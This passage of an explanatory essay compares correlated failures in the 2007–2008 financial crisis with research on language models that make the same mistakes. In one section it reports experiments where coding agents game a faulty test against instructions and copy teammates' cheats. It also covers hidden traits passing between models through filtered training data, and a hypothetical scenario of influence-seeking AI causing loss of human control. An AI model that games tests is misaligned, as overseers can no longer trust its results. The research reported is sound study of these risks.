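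This did not protect them against trouble at one or two companies. A single default can cause losses on an equity tranche but not on the middle one. On May 5, Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. One large hedge fund then apparently closed its position, although MacKenzie and Spears could not confirm which. To do so, it had to buy insurance on equity tranches, which raised the price of that insurance, and sell insurance on middle tranches, which lowered the price there. Both price changes caused losses for everyone with the same trade. As others closed their positions too, prices moved further.

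Several hedge funds and some banks lost heavily, but no large firm collapsed and the press paid little attention. On some days the standard Gaussian copula software could not find any correlation that matched market prices. A banker told the *Financial Times* that people had thought the models were almost infallible. One of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees disagreed and said traders knew the hedge worked only if nothing else changed. If so, traders crowded into the same trade even though they understood the model's limits.

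### A model that few of its users believed

Five of the modellers MacKenzie and Spears interviewed before the 2007 crisis gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four criticised it, including some who had helped develop it. The fifth, a junior modeller, defended it but admitted that it made extreme events look too rare. The sample is small, but hindsight did not shape their answers.

They complained mainly that the model allows only one correlation per pool, while matching market prices required a different one for each tranche. One modeller called the model "an elaborate interpolation", meaning that it filled the gaps between known prices rather than explaining them.

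Bonuses help explain why banks kept using the standard model. A trader might sell a ten-year deal for $100 when it was worth $95, and want the $5 profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants would allow this only if the valuation was credible and the trade was properly hedged. They usually used the standard model to judge both, as did the bank's risk managers. A monthly service called Totem let banks compare their valuations with those of other banks, so unusual ones stood out.

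A hedge works only if prices move as expected, and most traders were setting prices with the copula. A modeller who understood the risks better than they did might therefore lose money for years before being proved right. J.P. Morgan developed the most popular version of the model but adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

Each bank had good reasons to use the same model as the others, whatever its staff thought of it, so showing people the flaws in a shared model may not be enough to make them drop it.

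The desks that used the copula in this way typically lost around $1 billion or less, which did not bring down their banks. The ruinous losses came from ABS CDOs, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Other departments usually handled these securities and did much less modelling. MacKenzie got a blank stare when he asked a senior figure at a firm that managed ABS CDOs which correlation model it used.

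Most of these firms relied on the rating agencies instead. Anyone could download Standard & Poor's rating software, and some firms used it to search automatically for the highest-yielding pool of bonds that would still earn large AAA tranches. Firms running the same search with the same software had a strong reason to buy the same kinds of bonds.

### Share funds in August 2007

In August 2007, forced selling hit quantitative funds that invested mainly in shares. These funds used computer models to choose hundreds of shares to buy and hundreds of others to sell short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The two sides were about equal, so a rise or fall in the whole market should have had little effect on them. Yet in the second week of August several of the most successful funds suffered record losses, and one Goldman Sachs fund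 lost more than 30 percent in a week.

The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). Each day it bought shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better. The strategy makes money when those price moves reverse and loses money when they continue, as they may when someone sells a large portfolio over several days. Its losses can therefore reveal forced sales.

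| Date in 2007 | Return without extra leverage | Return with leverage of eight to one |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The leverage figure counts both the shares bought and the shares sold short, so the fund in the first column is already at two to one. The strategy's average daily return fell from 0.57 percent in 1998 to 0.15 percent in 2006 as more money went into it. Khandani and Lo chose eight to one because a fund would have needed almost that much leverage to earn what it had in 1998.

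A fund that began August 7 with $100 of its own money and leverage of eight to one would have had about $75 by the evening of August 9. If it had kept that leverage through the rebound, it would have recovered to about $93. Halving the leverage would have reduced any further losses, but the fund would have recovered to only $84.

The wider stock market rose on August 7 and 8, so bad news about shares in general cannot explain the losses. The rebound suggests that the sellers needed cash and had not learned anything bad about the companies. Khandani and Lo inferred that someone had quickly sold one or more large portfolios, perhaps to meet margin calls on mortgage investments. Funds with similar portfolios then lost money and sold too. In August 1998, when Russia's default caused heavy losses at bond funds, the same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress.

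The portfolios were similar because managers had studied the same historical prices and found the same patterns, such as a tendency for cheap shares to do well. Many also used the same few commercial programs to measure risk.

In a follow-up paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) tested this explanation with five well-known measures for choosing shares. If funds that used these measures were selling, trading should have been unusually heavy in the shares that the measures ranked highest and lowest. Before July, the measures had never explained more than 5 percent of the differences in trading between shares, but in early August they explained more than 10 percent. Khandani and Lo also found signs that traders who normally buy when others are selling had pulled back starting on August 8.

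Khandani and Lo stress that all of this evidence is indirect, because they had no access to any fund's records. They wrote in their first paper that some people in the industry already knew what had happened, but doubted this in their second because even the funds involved may not have seen the wider picture.

The general danger was easier to see. By the start of 2007, a commercial database listed more than $160 billion in funds of this type, and anyone could have calculated that their strategies were earning less and needed more leverage. The risk from crowding was therefore visible but largely unexamined. Almost no one could tell which fund would sell first, or when.

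### Lenders who could not find the losses

On August 10, while the share funds were recovering, banks were becoming afraid to lend to each other. The extra interest they charged for a three-month loan, above expected overnight rates, had averaged 0.11 percentage points for years. It rose from 0.15 points on August 8 to more than 0.5 on August 10 and more than 0.9 by mid-September.

In *The Panic of 2007*, Gorton (2009) describes the panic as a bank run by short-term lenders rather than depositors. Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were among the first targets. Banks and others had set up these companies to borrow for short periods and buy longer-term securities. In August 2007 Standard & Poor's reported that only about 2 percent of SIVs' holdings were subprime and home equity securities, and about 0.3 percent were ABS CDOs. Lenders stopped renewing their loans to SIVs anyway. By December,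 the market for the commercial paper that SIVs and similar vehicles issued had shrunk by $404 billion, about a third of its peak.

Gorton argues that the lenders could not tell who would bear the losses. To check an SIV, a lender might have had to trace its holdings through a CDO to a mortgage security, and from there to thousands of loans. Everyone could see from the ABX index that subprime securities were losing value, but not who owned them.

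Refusing to lend could be sensible even if most borrowers were sound. Suppose two borrowers in 100 will fail and repay only half of what they owe, and the lender cannot tell which two. The expected loss is 1 percent, while a one-month loan at 5 percent a year earns only about 0.4 percent. The lender is better off keeping its cash, so the 98 sound borrowers lose their funding too. Borrowers can therefore fail together even if they own different assets. Lenders also had a more direct reason to worry about SIVs, which had invested about 41 percent of their money in the financial sector.

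The run helps explain how losses on one type of loan could threaten the whole system. Khandani and Lo cite the economist Markus Brunnermeier, who pointed out in 2008 that expected mortgage losses were no larger than the wealth lost when American shares fall 2 or 3 percent. According to Gorton, the Bank of England estimated that year that subprime losses would eventually reach $170 billion, while market prices implied $380 billion. Fear and a shortage of cash probably explain part of the gap. But Larry Cordell and colleagues later projected losses of $420 billion on ABS CDOs alone, which suggests that the figure implied by market prices was more reasonable than the Bank's estimate.

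### What supervisors and rivals could see

Even a complete list of who owned mortgage bonds would not have shown who would lose money. A CDO could use credit default swaps to take on the risk of a bond it did not own. Gorton reports that loans from 2006 backed $15.7 billion of new BBB subprime securities, while CDOs took on $30.3 billion of exposure to that year's securities. A bank that owned an AAA tranche could also keep the bond and pass the risk to an insurer.

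Each bank knew what AIG had promised to pay it, but not what AIG had promised everyone else, so a bank could check its own contract carefully and still not know whether AIG could pay everyone at once. Only AIG could easily see that it had insured about $80 billion of securities. If it had to hand over collateral equal to any fall in their value, a 10 percent fall would require $8 billion in cash or safe bonds.

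The senior tranches that banks had kept posed a similar problem. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS each knew what they owned but could not see the others' books. Their supervisors had better access. UBS answered to the Swiss authorities, while Citigroup and Merrill Lynch had American supervisors, which the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority found had the power to restrain them. The Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal supervisor of AIG's parent company, could have asked for a total of AIG's swaps.

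No single supervisor could see all four firms' positions, and Congress had exempted most swaps from regulation in 2000. Gorton also notes that a regulated investor's reports might not make the risk of its holdings clear. An AAA tranche of an ABS CDO could look like any other AAA security in a summary of a bank's assets. Hedge funds and SIVs were even harder to monitor, although the banks that sponsored SIVs or lent to hedge funds knew something about them.

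But in November 2007, analysts at Lehman Brothers were able to estimate roughly which kinds of investors held AAA CDO tranches, using bond insurers' quarterly accounts and rating agencies' reports. Douglas Lucas's forecast of Ambac's losses, made the same month, was also close to the actual losses. Supervisors could have demanded much better information, and earlier. The IMF's experts had given them a reason to in 2006, by warning that nobody knew where the mortgage risk had ended up.

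These overlapping positions are the best example of a hidden risk in the crisis, though they were hidden mainly from lenders and rival firms. Supervisors could have collected most of the figures for the largest banks and AIG, so for them the risk was largely unexamined rather than hidden. But someone who added up the positions in 2006 would have found a huge quantity of AAA securities, which might have been reassuring. To see the danger, they would also have needed to question the correlation assumed in the ratings.

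### When diversification makes banks alike

Regulators and investors usually want each bank to spread its risks. In 2011 Andrew Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, and the ecologist Robert May argued that this can make the whole system more fragile. If every bank spreads its money across the same assets, each is less likely to fail on its own, but the banks become so alike that one shock can make them all fail together.

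In an invented example, two assets each have a 9 percent chance of losing 10 percent of their value and a 1 percent chance of losing 20 percent. The two assets' losses are independent. Each of two banks fails if it loses more than 8 percent.

| Outcome | Each bank holds a different asset | Both banks hold half of each asset |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank fails | 10% | 2.8% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 2.8% |
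| Both banks fail | 1% | 2.8% |

In this example, diversification makes each bank much safer but nearly triples the chance that both fail. It does more harm than good only if losing both banks is more than ten times as harmful as losing one. That is plausible if a surviving bank could take over the failed bank's lending, but it is not obvious.

More capital can remove the conflict. If each bank could survive a 16 percent loss, the chance that both fail would be 0.01 percent whether or not they diversified, and diversification would still make each bank safer.

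Real banking systems are far more complicated, and the physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on such simple models before testing them statistically. He asked whether anyone would fly in a paper plane scaled up to the size of a 747, according to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?* The economist Thomas Lux was more favourable and argued that research on systemic risk should draw on what is already known about networks.

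The argument also may not fit 2008 well. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch got into trouble because they had concentrated too much of their money in securities that depended on American house prices, not because they had spread it too widely. The argument fits some foreign buyers better. American mortgage bonds could look to a German or Italian bank like a way to depend less on borrowers at home, but they gave it the same exposure as banks in other countries that had bought them too.

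Nicholas Beale, who led a study of the same problem, proposed requiring banks to hold more capital the more their investments add to systemic risk. This would give banks a reason to choose different investments, without a regulator telling each one what to buy. In the Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011), Beale warned that making regulation more uniform around the world without fixing this problem could make the next crash much worse. His proposal would require supervisors to compare what different banks own.

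## Experiments on whether AI models make the same mistakes

A supervisor has to see two banks' books to find out how alike they are. Comparing two AI models is easier, because anyone with access to both can give them the same questions. Most research on shared mistakes covers large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and use in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A user can check one model against another if they fail on different questions, but the second model adds little if both fail on the same ones, even when they come from different companies.

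### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often two models agree is not enough, because good models agree mainly by both being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. If two models answer correctly with probabilities A and B and their errors are independent, the chance that they are both right or both wrong is:

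expected agreement = A × B + (1 − A) × (1 − B)

For two models that are each right 90 percent of the time, this comes to 82 percent. A similarity score then shows how far the observed agreement exceeds it:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91 percent of questions, their similarity score is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A score of 0 means they fail together no more often than by chance. For two equally accurate models, the formula is the same as the one for default correlation, with errors in place of defaults.

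The formula counts two different wrong answers as agreement, since both models failed. Goel and colleagues therefore devised a stricter score that treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure, counting how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. If the models chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time.

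### Three models and a vote

A common safeguard is to ask several models and take the majority answer. Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong about 0.7 percent of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

Now suppose 5 percent of inputs belong to a rare class that all three models handle badly. Each model is wrong on 81 percent of these inputs and 1 percent of ordinary ones, so it is still wrong 5 percent of the time overall. Within each class, the models' errors are independent.

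| Inputs | One model wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (95% of inputs) | 1% | 0.03% |
| Rare class (5% of inputs) | 81% | 91% |
| All inputs | 5% | 4.6% |

Voting almost eliminates errors on ordinary inputs but makes them more common on the rare class. Adding models would not help. With very many models, the majority would be right on every ordinary input and wrong on every rare one, so it would be wrong 5 percent of the time overall, the same as a single model.

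If the test set contains no rare inputs, the vote appears to fail 0.03 percent of the time, about 1/150 of its true failure rate. A tester would also find no correlation between the models' errors, because there is none on ordinary inputs, although the correlation across all inputs is 0.64. Mortgage analysts had the same problem when they used default records from years without a national fall in house prices.

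### What hundreds of models got wrong

Kim and colleagues used two public leaderboards that record how each model answered each multiple-choice question. The company Hugging Face ran one, mostly for models that anyone can download, and Stanford University runs the other, called Helm.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer expected by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
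| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Almost every pair of models gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. The most striking pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3. Both were wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models. A customer who compared their answers to find mistakes would have caught almost none of the errors they shared.

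The chance figures assume that a model picks at random from the wrong options when it doesn't know the answer. But real questions often include one tempting wrong answer that people choose too, so part of the agreement above chance may have nothing to do with how companies build models.

In another test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75 percent, because all the firms would interview the same people. Some of the excluded applicants were poor candidates, so rejecting them was not a mistake.

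The simulation also produced a result in favour of similar models. Firms competing to hire got the best-rated applicants by using the newest models. These models' ratings were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

More accurate models also made mistakes that were more alike. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. For two models whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average, the estimate was about 74 percent. Goel and colleagues found the same trend when they sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in its group.

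Models can fail together less often even as their errors become more correlated. Suppose two models each err 30 percent of the time, with an error correlation of 0.4. They fail together on about 17 percent of questions. If their successors each err 10 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.6, they fail together on only about 6 percent. Users are safer overall, but checking one model against the other catches a smaller share of its errors, 36 percent instead of 42 percent.

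Shared mistakes matter because companies increasingly use language models to grade other models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent.

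### Shared mistakes or hard questions

The main objection to these results is that some questions are simply harder than others. Two students who have never met will both tend to fail the hardest questions in an exam, and nobody would accuse them of thinking alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed both leaderboards with a model from educational testing:

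P(correct) = N(a × θ + d)

Here θ is the language model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and N is the bell-curve function that the Gaussian copula also uses. Allowing each question its own difficulty sharply reduced most of the excess correlation and made some of it slightly negative.

But Jo and colleagues themselves demonstrated a weakness in the adjustment. They had no independent measure of difficulty, so they estimated it from the language models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method mistakes their shared failures for evidence that the questions are hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed to err independently. Correlation appeared as they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the questions that OpenAI's models missed.

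They also proved that a flexible enough statistical model can explain away any pattern of agreement. So there is no single correct number for correlated errors, because the result depends on which similarities the analyst treats as normal. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models were independent or whether the sample was too uniform to show otherwise. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models fell into two groups that seemed to match their developers rather than their abilities. The researchers concluded that some of the similarity there was real.

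This dispute matters less than it seems to for someone who relies on a vote. In the invented example, the models err independently within each class of inputs, so allowing for difficulty would remove all the correlation, but the majority would still be wrong 4.6 percent of the time. The cause matters more when choosing a remedy. A human reviewer may catch the mistakes if the questions are hard only for language models, but will not help much if they are hard for everyone.

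*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) helps to separate these cases by measuring difficulty from people's answers instead. Nine models from seven developers judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. Kohli treated their majority answer as correct and counted pairs on which they disagreed as harder.

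The nine models' majority vote was right 72 percent of the time. If the models had erred independently, it would have been right about 94 percent of the time, allowing for how difficult people found the items. That difficulty explained only about 7 percent of the gap, or 14 percent with a finer measure, so the models were often wrong together on items that people found easy. However, many of the sentences are ambiguous, so some of the "mistakes" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share.

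### How much another opinion adds

Kohli also estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli found r = 0.39, so nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The result was similar on two other sets of questions. By the same measure, human annotators were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

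All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On 29 of the 51, all nine gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in eleven, and a user could not have spotted these errors from the votes. The more sophisticated methods Kohli tried for combining the answers closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

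The best single model matched the panel on the main test and beat it on the other two, but a user does not always know in advance which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5 percent correct, so the panel's 72 percent was better than choosing a model at random. The panel's models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are older than the best current models, so the exact figures may not hold for newer ones.

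*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a benchmark from October 2026, found the same pattern in a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. In the same benchmark, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98 percent, but a user who did not know the answer could not tell which model was right.

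Copies of a single model are even less independent. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running on the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. When they traded with each other in a market, they were right 68 percent of the time, no better than one agent working alone.

Voting can still work despite correlated errors if the wrong answers differ. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that an open-ended problem may have many wrong answers but only one right one. If a model solves a maths problem 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives a different wrong number each time, the right number will usually win a vote among many attempts. This did not apply to the Colombian questions, where the models' mistakes converged on one tempting option.

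### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests to chatbots have no correct answer. For these, researchers measure how similar the models' responses are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They converted every response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 across pairs of models, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for responses to unrelated requests.

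Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba produced the same sentence when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of iPhone cases. When the models wrote a metaphor about time, most compared time to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that responses to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other even if they contain different ideas. When they compared responses that answered the same request with clearly different ideas, between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs still had similarity scores above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Ordinary pairs of responses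 to the same request passed that level two to three times as often, so the shared request did not explain all of the similarity.

They also repeated the request for a time metaphor with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80 percent of the responses, but "time" was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the wording of the request made the responses more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues noted that nobody had collected human responses for comparison, and many people would probably write about a river too. None of these responses is a mistake, so the results are weaker evidence of shared errors than the multiple-choice tests. But the results suggest that people who ask different chatbots for ideas may get less variety than they expect.

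### Why models might fail alike

Models make the same mistakes partly because they share origins. Developers often adapt a base model, which a company has already trained on general text, to their own purposes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised the rate of identical wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. On Helm, coming from the same company raised it by only 2 points, much less than high accuracy did.

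Shared training data could explain why models from different companies also fail alike, but this is harder to test because companies seldom publish what they train on. Jiang and colleagues suggested overlapping data and training on other models' output as possible causes, but left the question open. Later stages of training may also contribute. Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes monoculture among models to training that rewards the answers people prefer.

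Training one model on another's output is easier to study, because researchers can control what passes between them. Cloud and colleagues did so in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), with a method that Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and repeat:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any response that contains anything but numbers.
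3. Train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often named cats, although cats never appeared in its training data. A company could therefore check every line of such data and still pass on a trait it did not want.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that a student model largely had to share a base model with its teacher to pick up a trait from the teacher's output. The paper tested this with a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A student built on the same Qwen model then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that the trace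 of a trait carried over between two versions of the same model but not between model families.

However, a shared starting point does not seem strictly necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between small models that began from different random settings and between models of different sizes, though these models still belonged to related families or processed text in compatible ways.

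Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect is robust. In the downloadable models they tested, it appeared only with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of numbers added to the model, and disappeared when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, a student named wolves 50 percent of the time with the opening instructions used in its training, but only 13 percent without them, close to the 9 percent measured before training.

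So far the experiments have mostly tested harmless preferences, such as a favourite animal. They show that a trait can pass from one model to another unnoticed, but they don't show that this is why rival chatbots get the same exam questions wrong.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In most of these tests, each model works alone, and models that get the same question wrong resemble banks that fail from a common shock. But companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a code editor. Agents in a team can read each other's work, and when one copies another's mistake, the error spreads in a way that resembles contagion between banks.

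Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested for contagion in 17 experiments. Agents received programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was faulty and always rejected correct code. The instructions told agents not to use tricks to pass the tests and to report any problem they could not solve. An agent could cheat, for example, by writing code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

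Seven percent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, which marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

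Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first problem, 11 percent of the other agents cheated in the round after the planted cheat, and 30 percent did three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 percent.

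Copying did not explain all of the cheating. In a separate experiment, 14 percent of agents cheated after seeing only six honest teammates fail the test. The agents in a network also all faced the same faulty test, which acted as a common factor. The habit did not persist across the network, as none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. It did persist within a single conversation, where 70 percent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem cheated on the next, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record.

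Every agent in the networks ran on the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Other models reacted very differently when one cheat by a teammate was accepted. The cheating rate rose from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A network of mixed models might therefore slow the spread, although Vaid did not build one. Assuming that one company's models always resist would be risky, because in another experiment Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model.

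### Trading without following the crowd

In at least one setting, language models follow the crowd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated with language models a trading experiment that other economists had run with finance professionals. Participants trade an asset one after another. Each receives a private clue about its value and can see the earlier trades. A participant herds by ignoring the clue and following the market.

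The language models made rational decisions 56 to 92 percent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. The models disregarded their own clue in at most 5 percent of decisions, compared with about 20 percent for people, and when the models did so, they traded against the market. Hansen and Lee concluded that wider use of AI trading advice could lead to fewer price bubbles.

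Hansen and Lee's result depended on the instructions. When they told the models to maximise profit, the models did herd where herding was profitable. Vaid found a similar sensitivity. Of 68 agents that worked alone and read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty record and did not see that sentence. It is therefore hard to predict how a model will behave in a group from one version of an experiment.

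The trading task also gave each participant a separate clue, which removed one of the main ways that traders end up with the same positions, namely using the same information. The share funds that lost money together in August 2007 did not need to copy each other, because they had found the same patterns in the same price data. If many investors ask one language model to interpret the same news, they may all get the same advice and make the same trades without copying each other.

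*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a simulated market of a kind that usually produces bubbles and crashes with human traders. The models mostly kept prices close to the asset's value, but their final portfolios were more alike than people's. *Machine Spirits* (2026), however, concluded that markets with such agents can behave in many ways, that it is hard to know whether a bubble will form, and that agents trying to maximise their earnings may make prices more volatile.

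## Shared AI models in use, and how far the comparison with 2008 holds

Correlated errors do the most damage when many organisations use the same few models for the same kind of decision. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting one crop everywhere, which lets a single disease ruin the whole harvest. Besides the obvious danger of a shared failure, monoculture can also do harm when nothing fails.

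### A better algorithm that leaves both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagined two firms that each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants using its own recruiters or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the highest-ranked person still available.

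In the paper's example, two firms are each hiring one person. The algorithm ranks A first and C second, but one firm's recruiters prefer B. If that firm follows its recruiters, it hires B, and the other firm uses the algorithm and hires A. If both use the algorithm, one hires A and the other has to take C, without an independent assessment.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee filling two posts. After making its first choice, the committee could hire the runner-up, or it could meet the next day and rank everyone again. Under several natural models of ranking errors, ranking again gives a better second hire on average.

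An invented example based on one of these models shows how this can trap both firms. Suppose hiring applicant A would earn a firm $20,000, B $10,000 and C nothing. Each pair of applicants in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for recruiters and by 0.46 for the algorithm. Recruiters then put A first 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm does so 60 percent of the time. The table shows what a firm earns on average.

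| The firm uses | Rival uses recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | $12,415 | $12,288 |
| The algorithm | $12,766 | $12,358 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each earns $57 less than if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the recruiters' at which this happens. A much more accurate algorithm avoids the problem. If the algorithm in the example never made a mistake, the firms would hire A and B and earn $15,000 each on average.

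The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and later work also suggests that the damage is usually limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the damage must be modest if firms choose rationally whether to adopt the shared algorithm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there, but leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to the algorithm's ranking instead of following it.

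*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* also describes a shared algorithm that could outperform separate ones by averaging all the firms' independent estimates of each applicant and giving every firm the result. The average contains more information than any single estimate, but averaging reduces only the errors that the estimates don't share. Nine language models in Kohli's tests provided only about as much information as two independent ones, so averaging their scores would help much less than if all nine were independent.

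### Being rejected by everyone

The firms in a market can make good hires overall and still treat some people badly. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, many more applicants got no interviews when every firm used the same model, even though no firm had become stricter.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, called this outcome homogenization and tested whether shared components cause it. On standard fairness datasets, models trained on the same data failed the same people more consistently. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so a regulator who compared only rejection rates by race or sex could miss much of it. Results were mixed for foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to particular tasks. How developers adapted the model made a significant difference, so two firms that build on the same model will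 not necessarily reject the same people.

Paul Christiano described a far more drastic possibility in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought training might produce systems that seek influence, and that these could eventually cause sudden breakdowns. In his account, a shock such as a war or a cyberattack pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures make the shock worse, which causes more systems to fail, until people can no longer recover control. This scenario is hypothetical and depends on AI systems having aims their developers did not intend. The chain of failures resembles the forced sales of 2007, when losses at one fund caused losses at the next.

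### How few suppliers firms rely on

Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76 percent of the financial firms it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57 percent used Google's, 35 percent used Anthropic's and 15 percent used the Chinese company DeepSeek's. These figures add up to 183 percent, so many firms use several suppliers. OpenAI was also the most popular supplier among regulators, at 48 percent. A regulator that checks a bank's work with the same model the bank uses may miss the same mistakes the bank did.

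The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, another British regulator, survey firms every two years. The Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that outside suppliers provided a third of all AI uses, up from 17 percent in 2022. The top three cloud computing suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud suppliers that firms named, while the top three model suppliers accounted for only 44 percent of the model suppliers named.

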